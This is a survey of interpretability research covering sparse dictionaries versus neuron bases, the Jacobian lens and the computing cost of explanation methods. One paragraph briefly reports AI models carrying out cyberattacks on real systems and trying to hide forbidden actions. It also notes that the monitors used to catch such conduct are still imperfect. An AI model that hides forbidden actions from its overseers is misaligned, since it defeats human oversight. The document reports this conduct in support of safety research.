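A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program ranks the nodes by their influence on the answer and keeps the most influential ones. The table shows the effect of pruning on one graph, for a prompt about another acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from the remaining tokens and latents.

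| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

According to Anthropic's announcement of the work, reading a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Faster chips don't shorten the reading, and longer prompts produce larger graphs.

Readers also need to know what each latent means. They can look at the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes, but at one minute per latent, one person would need about 250 working years to label Haiku's 30 million latents. Language models therefore write most labels. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries, has one for a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. A small Gemini model labelled one latent in that dictionary "clean and prepared processing", which would tell a reader very little.

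Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. People also made mistakes, though. Looking only at example texts, the researchers thought a latent for "6 + 9" meant that the sum ends in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no complete list of cases to check for a latent that seems to represent something such as a kind of refusal.

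Language models also grade the labels, and these grades suggest that larger dictionaries are easier to interpret. But sparse autoencoders for networks with random weights can also score well on such measures, so a good average score doesn't prove that the latents reflect anything the network learned.

A larger dictionary can also split a concept into pieces that are too small to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. The researchers had to group related latents by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

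### The case for plain neurons

If neurons are readable as they are, researchers don't need to train a dictionary or worry about reconstruction errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and built a circuit-tracing method on them. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. However, their test zeroed all activations below a cut-off, which presumably removed the negative ones, and strongly negative activations also carry information in many newer models.

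*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) made a broader case against superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the image-model circuit that introduced the idea and now thinks the team misread it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, because under superposition, having fewer neurons should have made each one respond to more unrelated things.

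The evidence on language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". This history makes the connection clear, but without one it is easy to invent a connection after the fact.

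Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relied less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy contrast. In a harder test, it simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

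That sparsity result comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 neurons per token to 290,000, based on the models' published layer sizes. Haiku's dictionary has 235 active latents per token. This comparison overstates the neurons' disadvantage, because the dictionary reproduces its model much less accurately and a single answer may depend on only a small part of those 290,000. Still, a large model uses too many neurons per token for a person to read its computation, even if each neuron is readable.

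*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and it promotes "John" in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

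They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts. These findings address much of the objection to neurons, but a reader who knows that a neuron promotes "John" still has to understand its mixed inputs to explain why it fired.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

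Both sides may be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs more compression because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, dictionaries would still be useful for reading the stream, as Neuronpedia's Llama dictionary does.

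### Larger models and different goals

Researchers have trained dictionaries on some very large models. In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, whose size it hasn't published. In 2025, Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. These dictionaries show what parts of a model represent, but circuit tracing also requires replacements for all the model's MLPs. Using the model's own neurons requires no extra training, and Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

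Two leading teams have meanwhile moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

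Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" in these cases. The model's written reasoning may not show this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It has also proved difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating internal activity into text has worked better.

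*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses one such tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how a small change in one layer's values affects the values in later layers. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives one linear map per layer, which turns the layer's activity into a list of words. An investigator can read this list much faster than an attribution graph, but the list doesn't show the steps that lead from one concept to the next.

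Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy gradients are a problem here too, because some tokens have derivatives noisy enough to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a map to each and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor results. It was better at finding the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

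## Running explanations on GPUs and TPUs

Most explanation methods spend their time running a neural network repeatedly, so faster chips can speed them up. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote three methods as matrix operations and ran them on Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip designed to multiply matrices. By their published times, the TPU was 13 to 98 times as fast as an ordinary processor (CPU), but only about 2 to 5 times as fast as a graphics processor (GPU), which most researchers already use. Other researchers have made similar gains on GPUs by improving the algorithms. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, 38,000 masked runs of a 1,000-token prompt take about four GPU-hours.

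### Three methods as matrix operations

Pan and Mishra's version of distillation uses a very simple surrogate, a single convolution. A convolution replaces each value in an array with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. These weights form the kernel $K$. If $X$ is the network's input and $Y$ its output, the surrogate has to satisfy $X * K = Y$, where $*$ means convolution. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which rewrites an array as a sum of waves, turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication, so a division gives the kernel:

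$$K = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(Y)/\mathcal{F}(X)\big).$$

The transform of two values is their sum and their difference, so an input of (3, 1) becomes (4, 2) and an output of (7, 5) becomes (12, 2). Dividing the transformed output by the transformed input, value by value, gives (3, 1), and transforming back gives the kernel (2, 1). To score a feature, the program sets it to zero, applies the kernel again and subtracts the result from the original output. With the 3 set to zero, the output is (1, 2), so the 3 contributes (6, 3).

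A two-dimensional Fourier transform is two matrix multiplications, one for the columns and one for the rows. Each column or row is independent of the others, so many cores can share the work. The TPU design that Pan and Mishra describe has a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, which perform 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle.

For Shapley values, the program builds a structure vector that contains the model's output for every subset of features. For the review "not bad overall", this vector contains the eight outputs from the table of masked reviews. Each Shapley value is a weighted sum of those entries, and the weights are the same for every classifier, so one matrix multiplication computes the values for all the words.

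For integrated gradients, the program computes the gradient at several points between the baseline and the input. It then solves a system of linear equations to find the polynomial through these values and integrates it numerically. If the gradient is 4 at the baseline ($\alpha = 0$), 1 halfway and 0 at the input ($\alpha = 1$), the polynomial is $4(1-\alpha)^2$ and its integral is 1.33. Joining the three points with straight lines would give 1.5.

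### The published times

Pan and Mishra ran all three methods on an Intel i7 CPU, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPU and a Google Cloud TPU v2. They applied the methods to VGG19, which classified small photographs, and ResNet50, which detected the Mirai malware from tables of processor data. The times are in seconds per ten inputs.

| Method | Network | CPU | GPU | TPU | TPU's gain over CPU | TPU's gain over GPU |
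|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | VGG19 | 550.7 | 29.0 | 15.2 | 36× | 1.9× |
| Distillation | ResNet50 | 1,456.1 | 176.0 | 36.8 | 40× | 4.8× |
| Shapley values | VGG19 | 580.2 | 77.1 | 18.3 | 32× | 4.2× |
| Shapley values | ResNet50 | 50.1 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 13× | 3.1× |
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 443.1 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 98× | 3.8× |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet50 | 17.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 22× | 2.0× |

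The gains in the table match the times, but several of the ratios in the paper don't. For Shapley values on VGG19, the paper reports a 16-fold gain over the CPU, although 580.2 divided by 18.3 is about 32. Its CPU ratios for integrated gradients, 25.7 and 10.8, compare the CPU with the GPU. The abstract reports an average 39-fold gain over "existing acceleration techniques", but this is the TPU's gain over the CPU for distillation.

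*ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) reimplemented the framework with a different GPU and got similar times. The TPU was again less than five times as fast as the GPU.

The networks explained on the three chips may not have been identical. ResNet50's accuracy was 79% on the CPU and 87% on the GPU and TPU, a larger difference than the choice of chip should cause. This probably matters little for the running times, but it would matter for comparing the explanations.

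### What the speed-up buys

The structure vector has one entry for each of the $2^n$ subsets, so a 32-fold speed-up, or five doublings, allows only five more features. If a CPU can handle 20 features in a given time, the TPU can handle 25, and 196 image patches are still far too many. Switching from the GPU to the TPU adds only about two features. Filling the vector also takes $2^n$ model calls, and the matrix form doesn't reduce that number. The paper's Shapley example has only 64 subsets because it uses just six features, all counts of processor events such as page faults.

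Distillation avoids this exponential growth, but a single convolution approximates a deep network poorly. When the kernel is fitted to one input and output, it has as many adjustable values as the output has entries, so it can match any output exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the kernel has captured anything about the network. The calculation fails if the transform of the input contains a zero, as it does for a uniformly grey image. It also requires the input and output to have the same size, and Pan and Mishra don't explain how they match an image with a list of class scores.

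The resulting scores can depend very little on the network. Each input value contributes the kernel, shifted to that value's position and multiplied by the value. In the example, the 3 contributes (6, 3) and the 1 contributes (1, 2), so the totals are 9 and 3, the same ratio as the inputs. Ranking pixels by total contribution therefore always puts the brightest pixel first, whichever network produced the output. Scoring the effect on a single class avoids this problem, but a convolution still can't represent an interaction between words, as in "not bad".

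Pan and Mishra give example explanations, such as one for a photograph in which a cat's face and ear score highest, but don't test whether the explanations are faithful. Bhat and Raychowdhury consider this form of distillation unsuitable for quick explanations because it has to fit a new surrogate for each input.

With many points, the equations in the polynomial step of integrated gradients become very sensitive to rounding errors. The gradient of a ReLU network also jumps along the path, and a smooth polynomial approximates these jumps poorly. Most of the computation is in the forward and backward passes, which a GPU or TPU can run quickly without this reformulation.

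### Better algorithms on the same chips

GPUs and TPUs help more with computing exact Shapley values when the model's structure removes the need to evaluate all $2^n$ subsets of features. Each path from a decision tree's root to a leaf contributes separately to the SHAP values, so *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) processes many paths at once on a GPU. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. A path with four features would leave most of a group idle, so the program packs several paths into each group. For the largest models, this raised the share of busy threads from 24–39% to 93–96%.

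For medium and large models, one Nvidia V100 GPU was 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 CPU cores at computing SHAP values for 10,000 rows of data. Small models gained little or nothing. For one medium model, the CPU was faster below about 180 rows because starting work on a GPU takes time.

The largest speedup for interactions between pairs of features was 340-fold, from six hours to about one minute, for a model of clothing images with 784 features. Much of this came from a better algorithm, which skips features that don't appear on a path. For ordinary SHAP values, the speedup on the same model was only 13-fold. On housing data with eight features, where there is little to skip, the speedup for interactions was 11-fold with the largest model. Mitchell and colleagues say that a CPU program may be able to use the same shortcut.

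Newer algorithms are faster still. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, write the Shapley value as an integral:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]\,dp.$$

Here, $S$ includes each of the other features with probability $p$. For "bad" in the three-word review, the average inside the integral is $-0.36(1-p)^2 - 0.06p(1-p) + 0.36p^2$, and the integral is −0.01, as before. For a tree, this average is a polynomial in $p$, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. Eight points are enough in practice, even for deep trees. Every path then requires the same eight calculations, which suits a GPU.

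Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.8 to 7 times as fast as GPUTreeShap on a GPU. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speedups of 2.5 to 12.7 times over GPUTreeShap. These programs explain only trees. They could speed up the final step of a method that fits trees to a language model's outputs, but not the calls to the language model.

Bhat and Raychowdhury made integrated gradients faster by placing more steps where the network's output changes more. In their example, the network's probability for the correct class reaches 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path from a black image to the photograph, and ends at 0.89. Most evenly spaced steps therefore fall where the probability changes little. Their method divides the path into up to eight intervals, runs the network at the boundaries, and gives each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of its change in probability.

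Suppose the probability changes by 0.83, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 in four intervals. Dividing 100 steps in proportion to the square roots of these changes gives the intervals about 69, 15, 8 and 8 steps. Without the square root, the last two intervals would get only one step each, and Bhat and Raychowdhury found that such a division gave too few steps to intervals where the probability changes little.

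On InceptionV3, an image classifier, this was 2.6 to 3.6 times as fast as even spacing for the same error. The speedup was largest when they required the greatest accuracy. They measured error as the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the network's output, so errors in individual scores could cancel out. Still, this software change gives about the same speedup as Pan and Mishra got from replacing a GPU with a TPU.

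### Approximate arithmetic

Siddique and colleagues tried to reduce energy use instead of running time. They replaced the exact multiplications in Pan and Mishra's framework with approximate ones, which need simpler circuits, and chose the level of approximation with an optimisation program. The explanations took about as long as before, but power consumption and energy use both fell by nearly half.

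The TPU's power figures come from a simulated circuit design, not from measurements on a real TPU. The paper also reports that performance per watt fell by half. This contradicts the main result, because halving the power at the same speed should double performance per watt.

The effect on the explanations is even less clear. For one image, Siddique and colleagues report correlations between −0.005 and 0.025 for integrated gradients at five levels of approximation. Even the most accurate level, which they describe as equivalent to ordinary 32-bit multiplication, reaches only 0.025. Either the approximate maps are almost unrelated to the exact ones, or the correlation measures something else. Either way, these figures don't support the claim that accuracy remains comparable.

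### Four GPU-hours for one explanation

These experiments used trees or image-sized networks. Language models are much larger, and SPEX's search for interactions needs about 38,000 model calls for a text with 1,000 features. With 70 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per call, the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token gives

$$38{,}000 \times 2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}000 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{18}$$

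operations. Assume that an Nvidia H100 GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. The explanation then takes 13,300 seconds, or 3.7 GPU-hours. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least two GPUs have to share the work. Together they would finish in just under two hours. Half the assumed speed would double the time, and a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 21 GPU-hours.

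Batching, or processing several inputs together, helps to reach such speeds. The GPUs have to read all the weights from memory even to process one token, and this takes two H100s about 21 milliseconds, but they can then use the same weights for many tokens. At the assumed speed, calculation takes longer than reading once there are more than about 120 tokens. A 1,000-token prompt is well past that point, so batching several such prompts adds little speed.

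Batching matters more for small models and short inputs. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) explained a small network that predicts mobile connection speed. A prediction took 5.2 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100. They estimated that running 16 masked inputs for SHAP in one batch would add about 15 milliseconds, whereas 16 separate predictions would take 83. Integrated gradients with five steps added 2.8 milliseconds, which kept the total below 10.

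The inputs in a batch can't depend on one another's results. LIME, KernelSHAP, SPEX and integrated gradients meet this condition, but the greedy search for sufficient pixels doesn't, because each query depends on the result of the previous one.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

A typical language model's internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two masked prompts begin with the same 600 tokens, a program can store the values it needs from the first run and start the second at token 601. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) used this to speed up leave-one-out. The text before the removed passage stays the same, so reusing its stored values saves about half the computation without changing the scores. For a 1,000-token document with 40 sentences, leave-one-out on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7 seconds instead of 14.

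Random masks benefit much less from reuse. If each word has a 50% chance of removal, each of 38,000 masks typically matches another for only about the first 15 words, because 15 words already have about 33,000 possible patterns. Even with the masks in the best order, reuse would save less than 2% of the work. The program can still reuse the computation for any fixed instructions before the text, but not for a question after it.

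AttriBoT's larger savings in computation come from scoring the text in stages, as MExGen does, and discarding unimportant passages with a smaller model, as Focus-LIME does. The fastest combinations were over 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out and matched the large model's scores better than earlier attribution methods did.

### Memory for internal values

Inspecting a model's internals, like computing gradients, requires memory for its activations. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate that storing three types of activation vector for every token and layer takes 5.9 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers of width 8,192. Running 16 integrated-gradients steps in one batch would require 94 gigabytes for those three types alone.

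How software uses memory can matter more than which chip it runs on. Desai and colleagues studied the logit lens, a method that translates each layer's activations into predicted words. An existing program ran the model again for each layer. Their version stores the activations during a single run and translates them afterwards. For 500 tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the time from 833 seconds to 20 on the same four GPUs.

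Fast software never stores attention weights. It calculates them in small blocks and discards each block after use. Storing all the attention weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a 16,000-token text would take about 500 gigabytes. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) keeps only the weights above a threshold. The weights for each token add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.01, at most 100 per token are kept in each attention head. This method increased the time per generated token by 4.9%, while recalculating the weights separately increased it by 22.7%.

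### Sharing the largest open models

At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. Few academic groups can run such a model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

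The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share hardware by keeping large open-weight models loaded on its servers. Researchers describe an experiment using NNsight, a Python library that sends it to the server as a graph of operations. The server carries out these operations while running the model and returns only the requested results. Researchers can read or change activations and compute gradients, so they can use both masking and integrated gradients.

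Sharing a remotely hosted model saves each researcher the time of loading it, which grows almost in proportion to the model's size, but communication adds a roughly constant delay. In the published tests, remote execution was faster than a local GPU server for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Sharing spreads the cost of idle hardware over many users, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for 38,000 masked runs. Sharing also doesn't provide access to proprietary models unless their owners offer it.

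Research tools can also slow a model down considerably. Software for serving models normally records the GPU's sequence of operations and replays it without waiting for the CPU. Inserting ordinary Python code breaks this sequence. Blum and colleagues changed the activations in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The time per generated token rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, both popular libraries, but only 1.2% with OrigaMI, which builds the change into the recorded sequence. They also ran OrigaMI on models with up to 123 billion parameters. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents an open-source plug-in that takes a similar approach and also reports a small slowdown.

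Some explanations need a lot of extra computation and memory even when the software is efficient. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running a sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time per token by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs, which left room for about 35 simultaneous requests instead of 50. OrigaMI can switch the autoencoders off and reuse their memory, so an operator could run them only when needed.

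### Returns on a faster chip

The benefit of a faster chip depends on how the computation needed for an explanation grows. A chip 100 times as fast would cut the 3.7 GPU-hours to just over two minutes. Sampled Shapley values would become only ten times as accurate in the same time, because their error falls with the square root of the number of calls. An exact calculation over all subsets could include six or seven more features. A faster chip would not make the masked texts more natural or reduce the hours a person needs to read an attribution graph.
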